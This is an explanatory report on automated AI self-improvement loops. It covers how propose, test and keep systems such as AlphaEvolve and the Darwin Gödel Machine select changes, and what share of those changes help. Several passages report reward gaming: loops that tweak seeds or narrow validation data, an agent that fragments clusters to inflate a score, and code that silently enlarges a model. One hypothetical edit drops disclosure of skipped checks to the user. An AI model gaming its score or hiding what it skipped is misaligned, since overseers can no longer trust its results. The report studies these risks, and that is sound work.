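# Mutation load and selection strength in automated AI self-improvement loops

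## How a propose, test and keep loop works, and the terms borrowed from genetics

An automated self-improvement loop improves a program, an AI agent or a recipe for training a model by trial and selection. A language model proposes a change, a test scores the changed version, and the loop keeps that version if the score is good enough. The next round starts from what the loop has kept. A run may last hundreds of rounds, and often nobody reads the individual changes during the run. Engineers use such loops to speed up software, search for mathematical constructions, rewrite the tools and instructions of AI agents, and find better ways of training models. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced that the company now offers one of these loops, AlphaEvolve, to its cloud customers.

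Two concepts from population genetics, the study of how a population's make-up changes over generations, apply to a propose, test and keep loop. Mutation load is the performance a population loses because its members carry harmful changes. Selection strength is how sharply survival depends on quality. Both matter for a loop because its test is imperfect and lets some harmful changes through.

Earlier designs for self-improving machines had other ways of deciding which changes to keep. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes two of them. EURISKO, a 1980s program, modified its own problem-solving rules but depended on its user to remove the unproductive ones. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raised its expected utility. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) points out that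 practical systems cannot produce such proofs. Present-day loops therefore run the new version and measure its performance. Measurement takes few resources and needs no human, but it can be wrong in a way that a proof cannot.

### One round, step by step

A round begins with a parent, the version that the language model will edit. The model receives the parent's code, usually with its past scores and some record of earlier attempts, and writes a change, called the proposal. Applying the proposal to the parent produces the child. The loop runs the child on a test and records the result as the selection score, which it uses to decide whether to keep or discard the change. Some children crash or will not start, so they never get a score, and their changes are called non-viable. Over many rounds, the kept changes form a lineage, a chain of edits that leads back to the starting version.

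*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) presents the simplest form of the loop as a short algorithm. In round k, the agent reads the log of all earlier rounds and writes a candidate script τ_k, which a fixed evaluator scores. If τ_k scores better than the current best script, τ_best, it becomes the new τ_best; otherwise the loop reverts to the old one. Each round adds a row to the log marked "keep", "discard" or "crash". The keep rate is the share of rows marked "keep", which is not the same as the share of changes that truly helped.

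What counts as one proposal varies between systems. In AlphaEvolve, the model writes its change in a single reply. A University of Virginia lecture contrasts this with NVIDIA's AVO, in which a coding agent can compile its code, run the scoring function several times and repair failures before it submits anything. Because the agent has already filtered its own attempts by the time of the keep decision, the share that are helpful will tend to be higher among submitted proposals than among everything the agent tried.

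### Three kinds of system

The first kind is evolutionary code search, in which the loop improves a program that solves some outside problem. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code the system may edit, and writes a function that returns one or more scores. In each round, the system draws a parent and a few other programs from a database and puts them into a prompt. The language model proposes search-and-replace edits. The system applies these edits, runs the child and stores it with its score.

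The paper illustrates this with an image classifier. In one reply, the model increases the number of network blocks from three to six and replaces the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's weights during training. The evaluator scores the two edits together. If the larger network helps a lot and the new optimizer hurts slightly, the score still rises and the loop keeps both edits. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Some loops limit it by allowing only one change at a time. For example, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) must propose a hypothesis about a single variable in each experiment.

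*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from Sakana AI that is similar to AlphaEvolve. One of its test problems is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The loop edits the program that computes the arrangement, scores it by the sum of the radii, and keeps earlier programs and their results in a fixed-size store. ShinkaEvolve also filters proposals before scoring them. Software compares the new code with the stored programs, and if the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.95, for example), a second language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. Proposals that fail this check are never scored, so any count that starts from scored children leaves them out.

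Agents that edit themselves form the second kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and a way of working. The model's weights stay frozen, and each round revises an agent's code. A separate model reads the logs of the agent's failures and suggests a feature, which the agent then writes into its own code. One such feature was an editing tool that can replace a single string, where the original could only overwrite a whole file. The score is the share of tasks solved on a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench, which consists of real issues from software projects. Because testing is expensive, Zhang and colleagues do it in stages on SWE-bench. Each child gets 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code and 50 more if it can, and the strongest candidates get 200 in total. An archive holds every agent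 that passes the first check.

Automated research pipelines, the third kind, edit the recipe for training a model. The best-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small repository that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It has three files that matter. One prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and nobody changes it during a run. The human writes the second, a page of instructions in plain language. The agent edits the third, which contains the language model's architecture and training procedure. Every experiment trains for exactly five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on; lower is better. According to the website Garry's List, the agent works on a branch in git, a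 program that records successive versions of files, and the improvements accumulate there as commits.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, applied the same pattern to a different task: building software that uses an error-prone transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person has recited. Their written protocol limits each experiment to one idea. The agent keeps a change only if the score improves, prefers the simpler of two equally good solutions, and stops after about 15 experiments in a row without improvement.

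### A single incumbent or an archive

Autoresearch is a single-incumbent loop, meaning that only one version is current at any time. Each proposal has to beat that version, and the loop removes the loser from the working copy. This rule is easy to follow and audit, but if the loop keeps a harmful change by mistake, all later versions inherit it until a new proposal happens to remove it.

An archive is a store of earlier versions from which the loop can draw later parents. It lets the search go back to a point before a bad change and branch off again. It also moves part of the selection from the keep decision to the choice of parent. ShinkaEvolve offers several rules for that choice. Under one of them, programs receive ranks r by score, with 1 for the best, and program i becomes the parent with probability

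p_i = r_i^(−α) / Σ_j r_j^(−α).

The parameter α sets how strongly the rule favours the best programs. At α = 0, every program has the same chance of being chosen. With four programs, the best has a 48% chance and the worst 12% at α = 1, compared with 70% and 4% at α = 2. As α grows without limit, the chance of editing the best program approaches 100%, which makes the loop close to a single-incumbent loop.

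The DGM weighs each agent by its score and by how much the search has already used it. If a is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves and n the number of its working children, its weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them and has no children gets about 0.05. The better agent's weight also drops to 0.05 once it has nine children. Weak agents therefore keep a real chance of becoming parents. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way to preserve versions that score poorly now but may lead to better ones later.

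"Keep" means different things in different systems. The DGM keeps any child that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The score then affects how likely the child is to be chosen as a parent. Autoresearch immediately discards a child that does worse than the current version. AlphaEvolve-style databases can also remove programs later. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how a full database ranks its programs by score or diversity and deletes some of them. Keep rates from different systems are therefore not directly comparable.

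### Mutation, fitness, selection and drift

In biology, a mutation is a change in an organism's hereditary material that its offspring can inherit. The counterpart in a loop is the proposal, and Lange and colleagues call the language model that generates it a mutation operator. Biological mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, whereas a language model is given the code, the scores and often a diagnosis of what went wrong. Its proposals can therefore lean consistently in one direction before any selection takes place. This lean, called proposal bias, can have good or bad effects.

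Fitness is the expected number of offspring that an organism contributes to the next generation. Researchers who build these loops usually apply the word to the selection score, which works well enough for a single incumbent. In an archive, the score and the expected number of offspring can differ. An agent's expected number of children in the DGM depends on both its score and how many children it already has, so a high score does not guarantee many descendants. More importantly here, an organism's fitness reflects every trait that affects its survival or reproduction in its environment, while the selection score covers only what a person chose to measure.

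Selection is the process by which variants with higher fitness become more common. A loop selects through its keep rule, its choice of parents and, where the store has a size limit, deletion. Drift is change by chance. In a small population, a gene variant can spread or vanish because a few individuals left more offspring than others by luck, and the smaller the variant's effect on fitness, the more its fate depends on chance. In a loop, drift is change in a property that selection does not act on, or whose effect is too small to show up in the score. Writers on automated research also use the word more loosely. Shin warns that a search can drift from the kind of model the researcher wanted, but this happens because departures from the instructions raised the score, which a geneticist would call selection.

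### Five proposals

In an invented example, an agent solves 50 out of 100 tasks on average. A single-incumbent loop makes five proposals in turn, tests each child once on the 100 tasks, and keeps the child if it beats the incumbent's recorded score. Scores vary by chance because language models do not behave identically each time. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the number solved would have a standard deviation of 5, so a score 4 above or below the average would not be unusual.

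| Proposal | True effect | True level of child | Error in test | Measured score | Score to beat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 53 | −1 | 52 | 50 | keep |
| B | −4 | 49 | +1 | 50 | 52 | discard |
| C | −2 | 51 | +4 | 55 | 52 | keep (wrongly) |
| D | 0 | 51 | −1 | 50 | 55 | discard |
| E | +1 | 52 | +1 | 53 | 55 | discard (wrongly) |

A and E are helpful changes, D is neutral, and B and C are harmful. The loop keeps C because of a lucky test run, which also leaves the recorded score at 55, four points above the incumbent's true score. E fails to beat that inflated score, so the loop rejects it. The log shows a gain of five points, but the true gain is one. If scores had no error and the effects simply added up, the loop would have kept A and E and reached 54. The keep rate is two in five, the same as the share of helpful proposals, but A is the only helpful proposal the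 loop keeps.

How often this happens depends on the kind of score. In the mathematical problems of *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve's evaluator is deterministic code. The radii of 26 fixed circles add up to the same sum every time, so a proposal like C could not pass by luck. But Zhang and colleagues note that benchmark results for coding agents can be noisy.

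### Held-out scores, and what no score in the loop measures

The usual check on an inflated score is a held-out score, which comes from testing the final version on items that neither the proposer nor the keep decision has used. In the example, running the final agent on 100 fresh tasks would give a score near 51 and expose the false gain. It would also reveal changes that help only on the particular test items, a fault the table leaves out. For one set of programming contests, Lange and colleagues used the public test cases as the selection score and then submitted the best program to a private set. Shin's agent searched for better ways of combining economic forecasts, using a score computed on data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the search had ended, and scored the chosen methods on them once. If the loop had used those years repeatedly, they would have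 become part of the selection score. Shin cautions that the language model may still retain information about the held-out years from its training.

A held-out score normally measures the same thing as the selection score, but on new items, so it cannot reveal a change in something that neither score measures. Suppose proposal A gained part of its three points by dropping a step where the agent told its user which checks it had skipped. Every number in the table would be the same, and the held-out score would still show the improvement. Candour towards the user is an unselected property in this case, because it plays no part in the keep decision. It is also value-relevant, meaning that it bears on whether the system acts as people intend.

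People who build these loops have raised the problem. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), loops with a single score are known to raise it by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation data, without improving the underlying capability. Shin observes that instructions in ordinary language do not constrain an agent the way executable code does, because the loop rewards whatever improves the score. Zhang and colleagues warn that a self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if benchmarks do not measure properties such as safety and robustness.

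Every kept change also has effects that the score doesn't measure. Over hundreds of rounds, these effects might cancel out, drift randomly, or add up in one direction because the proposals lean that way or because the unmeasured property tends to change with the score. The central empirical questions are which of these happens to honesty, safety and other properties related to values, and whether a stricter standard for keeping changes prevents the harm or only selects more strongly for what the score already measures.

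## What share of changes help in code search and automated research

Published figures for the share of changes that help range from about 3% to about 33%, and differences in counting explain much of the spread. Some researchers divide by everything the language model wrote, others by the experiments that finished. Some count a change as helpful if it beats its parent, others only if it beats the best version so far. Many give no share, and Xing, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* that most evolutionary code-search systems report only the best of many runs. In FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, 4 of 140 runs (2.9%) reached a target. Each run tried a great many changes, so this rate isn't comparable with the 3% from one well-known autoresearch run.

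### Rules for counting

A count needs a named measure, a version to compare with, and a margin below which differences are too small to matter. Let q be a version's true quality on the chosen measure, meaning its average over many tests. A proposal that turns parent p into child c has the effect

δ = q(c) − q(p).

With a margin ε, the proposal is helpful if δ is above ε, harmful if δ is below −ε, and neutral in between. Non-viable proposals have no δ.

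The log of a run does not contain δ. It contains measured differences, which include test error, and the keep decisions that followed from them. Let h, n and d be the shares of helpful, neutral and harmful proposals, and k_h, k_n and k_d the probabilities that the loop keeps a proposal of each type. The keep rate is then

K = h·k_h + n·k_n + d·k_d.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 proposals, 10 are helpful, 30 neutral, 40 harmful and 20 non-viable. If the loop keeps 80% of the helpful changes, 20% of the neutral ones and 5% of the harmful ones, it keeps 8 + 6 + 2 = 16. The keep rate is therefore 16%, although only 10% of the proposals are helpful, and half of the kept changes do not help. Many other mixtures would also give 16%, so nobody can calculate the helpful share from the keep rate without knowing how accurate the test is.

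Some keep rules, like the DGM's, do not require an improvement. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs of four code-search frameworks on a common pool of tasks. OpenEvolve, which maintains an archive, accepted all 4,267 of its programs, while GEPA accepted 429 of 2,137, or 20%. That gap reflects the admission rules and is a poor measure of the quality of the proposals. The system in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) may admit a child for its diversity, or for a good trade-off between quality and complexity, even if the parent scores higher. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) reports an overall acceptance rate of 52% for a loop that evolves written rules for improving coding prompts. One operator, which merges existing candidates, has a rate of 100% because merged candidates skip the test batch that the others must pass.

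Whether a change counts as helpful can depend on which version it is compared with. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) separates a local difference, the child's score minus the parent's, from a global one, the child's score minus that of the program that started the run. If the starting program scores 50, the parent 60 and the child 57, the local difference is −3 and the global difference is +7. The last change lowered the score, but it would count as a success if every child were compared with the starting program.

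The parent's quality matters for a similar reason, because a weak parent is easy to improve. In one example from Pelleriti and colleagues, an edit raised the score by 9,248 points by moving a C++ type definition to an earlier line, without changing the algorithm. The parent probably failed to compile because it used the type before defining it. If so, any repair would have raised the score to that of a working program. Archive loops sometimes draw weak parents, so they will tend to record more gains over the parent than single-incumbent loops, even when the same language model proposes the edits.

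The share of changes that help also depends on whether failed attempts are counted. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), about a system that automates research on recommendation models, gives unusually full figures for a ten-day window. The system made 886 attempts to produce a proposal and delivered 262 of them to the agent that runs experiments. Of 200 delivered proposals that the researchers followed up, 177 yielded a verifiable measurement. If those 200 are typical, about 26% of attempts ended in a measurement, so if 20% of measured experiments helped, only about 5% of attempts did. Figures from other systems omit much of this loss. When a proposed patch is invalid, ShinkaEvolve sends the language model an error message and asks for another, as Lange and colleagues describe, so a count of its scored children leaves out many of the non-viable proposals.

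A test also limits how finely results can be sorted. With the noisy 100-task test from the invented example, one measurement cannot distinguish a true effect of +1 from zero. Nearly every child will score a little above or below its parent, so the log will show few neutral changes even if most are neutral. A pass-or-fail test has the opposite fault because it treats all passing changes as equal.

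Finally, a change may raise the score but harm something else. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), which describes a loop that improves a search-ranking model, reports that the agent occasionally raised the score with incorrect code. One such change improved ranking accuracy, but it silently made the model larger, and the gain did not come from the idea under test.

### Random edits as a baseline

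Long before language models wrote code, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured what random edits do to working programs. They took 22 programs that passed their own test suites, from small sorting routines to widely used tools such as grep. To each copy they applied one random edit, which duplicated, deleted or swapped pieces of source code or of the compiled assembly code. For a program P, a test suite T and a set of edit operations M, they defined mutational robustness as

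MutRB(P, T, M) = mutants that compile and pass T / all mutants.

The average was 36.8%, and no program fell below 21.2%. To avoid inflating the number, Schulte and colleagues edited only code that at least one test executes, since an edit to any other code would pass automatically. They also counted variants that compiled to identical assembly code only once.

On this measure, the other 63% were harmful or non-viable, and the formula does not separate the two. No edit could count as helpful, because the original programs already passed every test. To look for hidden benefits, the researchers planted bugs in 11 programs, generated 5,000 neutral variants, and ran them on a test they had held back. In eight of the programs, at least one variant passed it, so some edits that looked neutral on the original tests were helpful on another.

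Weak tests explain part of the neutral share. The share averaged 26.7% for sorting programs whose tests cover all the code, 29.8% for a set of benchmark programs with thousands of tests, and 43.7% for everyday software with patchier coverage. The researchers also replaced the tests for bubble sort, a simple sorting algorithm, with a check that the program compiled and did not crash. For the same program and kinds of edit, the neutral share rose from about a quarter to 84.8%. But even thorough tests left more than a fifth of random edits neutral.

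Programs that pass the same tests can still behave differently. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand and concluded that at least 29 were not equivalent to the original. Twelve printed different whitespace, ten changed internal variables without affecting the output, and six did extra or redundant computation. All 35 still sorted correctly, so the researchers regarded them as valid alternatives. They could judge this because a sorting program has a short, complete specification. An agent that writes code and talks to users has no such specification, so a reviewer would have to decide whether each unscored difference mattered.

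These differences can also accumulate. In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues applied neutral edits to insertion sort one after another, discarding any variant that failed a test. After 250 steps they had 100 programs, each 250 edits away from the original. On average, the programs had grown longer and become more tolerant of further edits. A program's test score can thus stay constant for hundreds of rounds while its code changes substantially.

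Unlike random edits, a language model's changes are directed toward a higher score and usually produce code that runs. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies evolutionary search to algorithms used in cosmology, counted 2,126 proposals from several models and included failures in the denominator. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, produced a working program 89.5% of the time and beat the parent program 32.9% of the time. Counting only programs that ran would raise the latter share to 37%. GPT-5 needed 4.9 proposals for each improvement (about 20%), and o4-mini needed 4.6 (about 22%). These are the highest shares of helpful changes in the sources here, and they measure improvement over the parent.

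### What 121 code-search runs contain

EvoTrace, the dataset behind the figures for OpenEvolve and GEPA, is the most detailed record of what such loops try. Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems, such as packing circles. The other ten come from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, and require C++ programs that find good solutions to hard optimization problems. The dataset contains 10,479 edits with a known parent.

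A language model assigned every edit one or more of nine labels. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets matched exactly for 74.5% of those edits. The main comparison is an odds ratio, which is the odds that an edit with a given label raised the score divided by the odds for edits without that label.

| Edit type | What the edit does | Odds ratio for a score gain |
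|---|---|---|
| External dependency | adds or removes a software library | 3.58 (104 edits) |
| Efficiency | gets the same result at lower cost | 1.61 (464 edits) |
| Architectural change | replaces a core block with a different approach | 1.55 (1,075 edits) |
| Composition | adds a component beside an existing one | lower |
| Hyperparameter tuning | changes numerical settings only | lower |
| Local refinement | adjusts a routine without changing its role | lower |
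| Bug fix | corrects a defect | lower |
| Pruning | removes a component | lower |
| Refactor | reorganizes code without changing behaviour | lower |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common label, so most of the loops' effort went to edits with a lower chance of success. Tuning still contributed, as it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits, and 1.27 times as common in the lineages of the final programs.

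Pelleriti and colleagues do not report the overall share of edits that raised the score, and the odds ratio of 3.58 is not enough to calculate it. If 5% of other edits raised the score, that ratio would mean a 16% chance for edits that change a library; if 20% did, it would mean 47%. Anyone could compute the overall share from the parent and child scores in their dataset.

The top figure is also the least reliable, because it rests on only 104 edits and external dependency is the only label on which the model and the human labeller did not agree well. Two-thirds of all edits carry more than one label, so an edit that adds a library often adds a new algorithm too. The example printed for this type replaced a placeholder comment ("Paste your original program here") with a complete optimizer built on the library JAX. The score rose by 0.991, but almost any working program would have scored higher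 than that parent.

About 95% of edits were on branches that contributed no code to the best program. A typical run made 99 edits, but the median lineage of the best program was only four edits long on the contest tasks and six on the mathematical ones. The other edits were not necessarily harmful, as some produced programs that beat their parents before a different branch overtook them.

Many edits repeated old work, so 100 proposals contain far fewer than 100 separate ideas. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added had already appeared in the same lineage and been deleted, typically five rounds earlier. In one run, an edit deleted the line that set a cooling rate to 0.99992. The line came back within five rounds, disappeared again and returned a second time. The share of such lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the lines as byte-identical,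 but according to their appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing.

To see whether successes were repeatable, the researchers took 36 edits that had set a new best score and, for each, gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original. At the median, they reached 76% of the original's score. Because the same prompt can produce a helpful change one time and a weaker one the next, the share of helpful changes depends on the model proposing them as well as on the program being changed.

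Pelleriti and colleagues found a more serious problem when they rescored the contest programs on private tests that the loops had never used. Across 30 pairs of a run and a problem, the final program did better than the starting one on the private tests in 9 cases, worse in 9, and the same in 12. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a higher public score. A chain of edits can therefore end below its starting point on private tests even if every step raised the public score. Because the figures compare only the first and last programs in each chain, they do not show how many single edits were false gains.

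The last experiment tested how much of the progress came from better numbers in an otherwise unchanged program. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out adjustable constants, usually about six per program. They tuned these with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try. After 24 trials each, 22 programs improved, 8 stayed the same and 6 got worse. For 15 of the programs, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the full run's best score, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from that run gave 0.886.

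The comparison suggests that on mathematical tasks, many of the late changes that count as helpful are small numerical adjustments that a conventional optimizer finds more efficiently. It does not make the early search redundant, because evolution had already supplied the structure of those programs.

### Autoresearch: 15 of 83, or 20 of 700

Karpathy's autoresearch has produced the most quoted numbers for research pipelines. The chart released with it is titled "83 Experiments, 15 Kept Improvements", a keep rate of 18%. Tan reproduces the chart's labels in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, and the first of the 15 is "baseline", the unmodified starting program. If the 83 experiments include that run, the agent kept 14 of 82 proposals, or 17%. Most of the labelled changes adjust a number, such as the batch size or a learning rate. In a run on eight GPUs with a larger, production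 version of the code, the agent kept 29 of 276 proposals, or 10.5%. Karpathy also reported a longer run that found about 20 useful changes among some 700, or roughly 3%.

Tan writes in the caption that every kept change helped and that the loop correctly discarded all the others, but one five-minute training run per change cannot establish that. One of the kept changes was a 5% warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. Karpathy later noted that its benefit did not reproduce in another session, and that a particular random seed did not help there either. That session started from a different version of the program, so the warm-up may have helped only the first version. The original improvement may also have been due to chance.

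Several differences could explain the drop from 17% to 3%. "Kept" is a decision by the loop, whereas "useful" is Karpathy's description of the changes after the run. The production code had also had more manual tuning, which leaves fewer easy gains. And the runs differ in length, which matters more than it may seem. Imagine a program with 20 possible improvements, and suppose that each proposal has a 1.5% chance of finding any given one. After N proposals, the expected number found is

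20 × (1 − 0.985^N).

This gives about 14 helpful changes after 83 proposals and 20 after 700. The same agent working on the same program would have a helpful share of 17% in the short run and 3% in the long one. The real runs used different code, so this only illustrates that a helpful share is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the run.

Karpathy then applied the roughly 20 changes to a larger model and reported that they carried over, cutting the time needed to train it to a fixed standard by about 11%. This is much better evidence than the decisions to keep each change, because luck in one small training run would not be expected to reappear at another size. Since the 11% gain is for all the changes together, the set could still include a few neutral changes or even a slightly harmful one. The larger model was also judged on the same kind of outcome, so the result is not evidence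 about effects on other outcomes. As Fortune (2026) points out, the agent was adjusting a much smaller model and not its own training, so its successes did not make it better at proposing changes.

### Language models against conventional tuning

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used autoresearch to compare language-model agents with conventional tuning algorithms. They gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and repeated each search three times. The conventional methods could change only 14 numerical or categorical settings, while one type of agent could edit the training code freely. Every method began at about 0.991 bits per byte, where lower is better.

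TPE, a conventional algorithm that models which settings tend to do well, reached 0.9768 on average. The code-editing agent reached 0.9814 with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026. The 0.0002 gap between Opus and TPE is far smaller than the standard deviation across repeated searches, which was 0.0027 for Opus and 0.0019 for TPE. The best (lowest) result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus could override a conventional optimizer in 30% of trials. Together with the tuning experiment on EvoTrace, this suggests that these loops improve small training programs largely by finding better settings, although stronger models have appeared since.

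In the same study, the non-viable share varied widely with the proposer. The code-editing agent ran out of memory in 19% of trials with a very small model, 12% with Qwen3.5-27B, 5% with Opus 4.6 and 3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random choices of the 14 settings ran out of memory in 56% of trials. When editing freely, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to write valid code in 87–94% of its attempts. However, a low failure rate does not guarantee progress. An agent restricted to the 14 settings ran out of memory in only 1% of trials but finished at 0.9904, barely better than the starting point. Ferreira and colleagues found that it had settled early in a narrow region, where its proposals were safe but mostly did not improve the result.

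Crashes also distort the denominator, the number of trials. An out-of-memory failure took less than 30 seconds, compared with five minutes for a full experiment, so methods that often crashed fitted more trials into the day. One averaged 629 trials with a 61% failure rate, while TPE averaged 317 with 11%. Measuring the share of trials that helped would penalize the first method for failures that took very little time.

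Other pipelines catch failures before training starts. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) reports more than 500 automated experiment cycles across four deep-learning projects, of which 18% failed a short dry run. Those failures would not appear in a log of completed experiments.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the autoresearch pattern to two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system and ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks. System A learns numerical representations of books. Its score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books most similar to their last purchase. Each System A experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. System B sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters and is scored on how similar the books in a cluster are. Each System B experiment took 6 to 52 minutes.

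The paper describes about 65% of System B's 150 or more experiments as productive, but this is not the share that helped. Chandran and colleagues count infrastructure failures, repeats of known failures and marginal tweaks as waste, so an experiment that ruled out a new idea could count as productive without improving anything. They give no keep rate for either system.

Chandran and colleagues' account of wasted iterations is more informative. Infrastructure problems consumed 18% of System A's iterations. In System B's worst run, 11 of 30 iterations failed in a row because the evaluator timed out, until a person intervened. The agent tried training for 100 epochs at least six times, despite instructions not to try this again because it caused overfitting. Five successive attempts to improve one design scored within ±0.008 of each other, which Chandran and colleagues regard as noise. Under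 the counting rules above, these changes are neutral, or at least their effects are too small for the test to detect.

The quality of the baseline may also affect how much an agent can improve on it. Engineers had spent two or three days on System B's baseline, and the agent's first phase of work nearly doubled the score, from 0.348 to 0.691. System A's baseline had taken four engineer-weeks. An agent that could change only the settings and architecture reached a Recall@6 of 3.73%, just below the baseline's 3.79%. Letting the agent edit the code freely raised this to 4.17%. Adding agents to repair code before it ran and to suggest new directions when progress stalled raised the best result to 6.90%. The tasks differ, so the quality of the baselines is only one possible reason for the contrast.

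Even the 6.90% depends on the test date. Chandran and colleagues evaluated the same model on 11 dates and found a mean of 6.18%, which is 1.63 times the baseline rather than 1.82 times. More than a fifth of the apparent gain over the baseline came from reporting the best date.

Changes to properties outside the score can be large in either direction. In System B, the agent found that it could raise the similarity score by creating more and finer clusters, until many held only one book and the hierarchy was unusable. The engineers had to add a constraint and another measure. In System A, during an experiment on something else, the agent found that about 83% of books had no representation because nobody had bought them together with another book. It wrote a fallback that used the books' text, and coverage rose 5.8-fold in one iteration. Nobody had asked for the fallback, and coverage was not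 part of the score. Both problems were found through information outside the score. People reviewed System B's results between runs, and System A's instructions included statistics about the data that showed the agent the gap.

### The shares side by side

Almost none of this work separates neutral from harmful changes, because that would require testing rejected proposals repeatedly. The rate of false keeps is also largely unknown. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes another production system for recommendation models, warns that an irreproducible gain becomes the baseline for later comparisons and can create the appearance of progress. It calls this the "KEEP ratchet" but doesn't estimate how often it happens. The table therefore lists what each source counted, and only some rows are estimates of the share of changes that help.

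| System and source | Denominator | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits, Schulte and colleagues | all single edits to tested code in 22 programs | passes the test suite | 36.8% neutral; the rest harmful or non-viable |
| Cosmology code, *MadEvolve* | all proposals by its best model | score above the parent's | 32.9% higher; 56.6% no higher; 10.5% non-viable |
| GEPA runs in EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues | 2,137 programs | accepted by the framework | 20% kept |
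| Contest tasks in EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues | 30 pairs of run and problem | private test score, start to finish | 30% better; 40% unchanged; 30% worse |
| Prompt rules, *From Failing to Passing* | all generated candidates | accepted by the loop | 52% kept |
| Autoresearch, first chart, Tan | 82 proposals, without the baseline | validation loss, one run each | 17% kept |
| Autoresearch, production code, Tan | 276 experiments | validation loss | 10.5% kept |
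| Autoresearch, longer run, Karpathy | about 700 changes | validation loss, then transfer to a larger model | about 3% useful |
| Code-editing agent, Ferreira and colleagues | all trials in 24 hours | ran out of memory | 3–19% non-viable, depending on the model |
| Deep-learning projects, *Deep Researcher Agent* | more than 500 cycles | failed a dry run | 18% non-viable |
| Amazon System A, Chandran and colleagues | more than 60 iterations | lost to infrastructure problems | 18% |
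| Amazon System B, Chandran and colleagues | more than 150 iterations | not a failure, repeat or marginal tweak | about 65% "productive" |
| Recommendation models, *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* | 200 delivered proposals | gave a verifiable measurement | 88.5% |

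## What share of changes help when agents edit themselves

In six runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system in which a coding agent edits its own code, about half of the edits produced an agent that no longer worked. The others raised the agent's score only slightly more often than they lowered it. Rong He (2026) worked out the effects of single edits in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, using the full logs that DGM's developers released.

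The runs as a whole produced large gains. Over 80 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a model from 2024) doing the editing, Zhang and colleagues' best agent went from solving 20% of its SWE-bench tasks to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in six programming languages, the best score rose from 14% to 38%, but this was measured on 50 tasks that the loop also used for selection. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller, as one would expect from the winner's curse.

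Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions. In the first, the initial agent makes every edit, so the editor never improves. The second has no archive, so the latest working agent always becomes the next parent, even if it scores worse than the one before. The third, the greedy version, always edits the agent with the best score. The table combines their best scores with He's measurements of single edits on SWE-bench.

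| Version | Best score, SWE-bench | Best score, Polyglot | Mean score change per edit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | +1.1 points (39 edits) | 7.2 |
| Initial agent makes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% | −0.7 points (24 edits) | 6.9 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | +0.1 points (25 edits) | 3.3 |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% | no logs analysed | |

### Edits that leave no working agent

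In the full DGM's run on SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the initial agent made all the edits. Zhang and colleagues' own counts are similar, at 51.3% and 32.5%. On Polyglot the gap was wider, at 75% compared with 23%.

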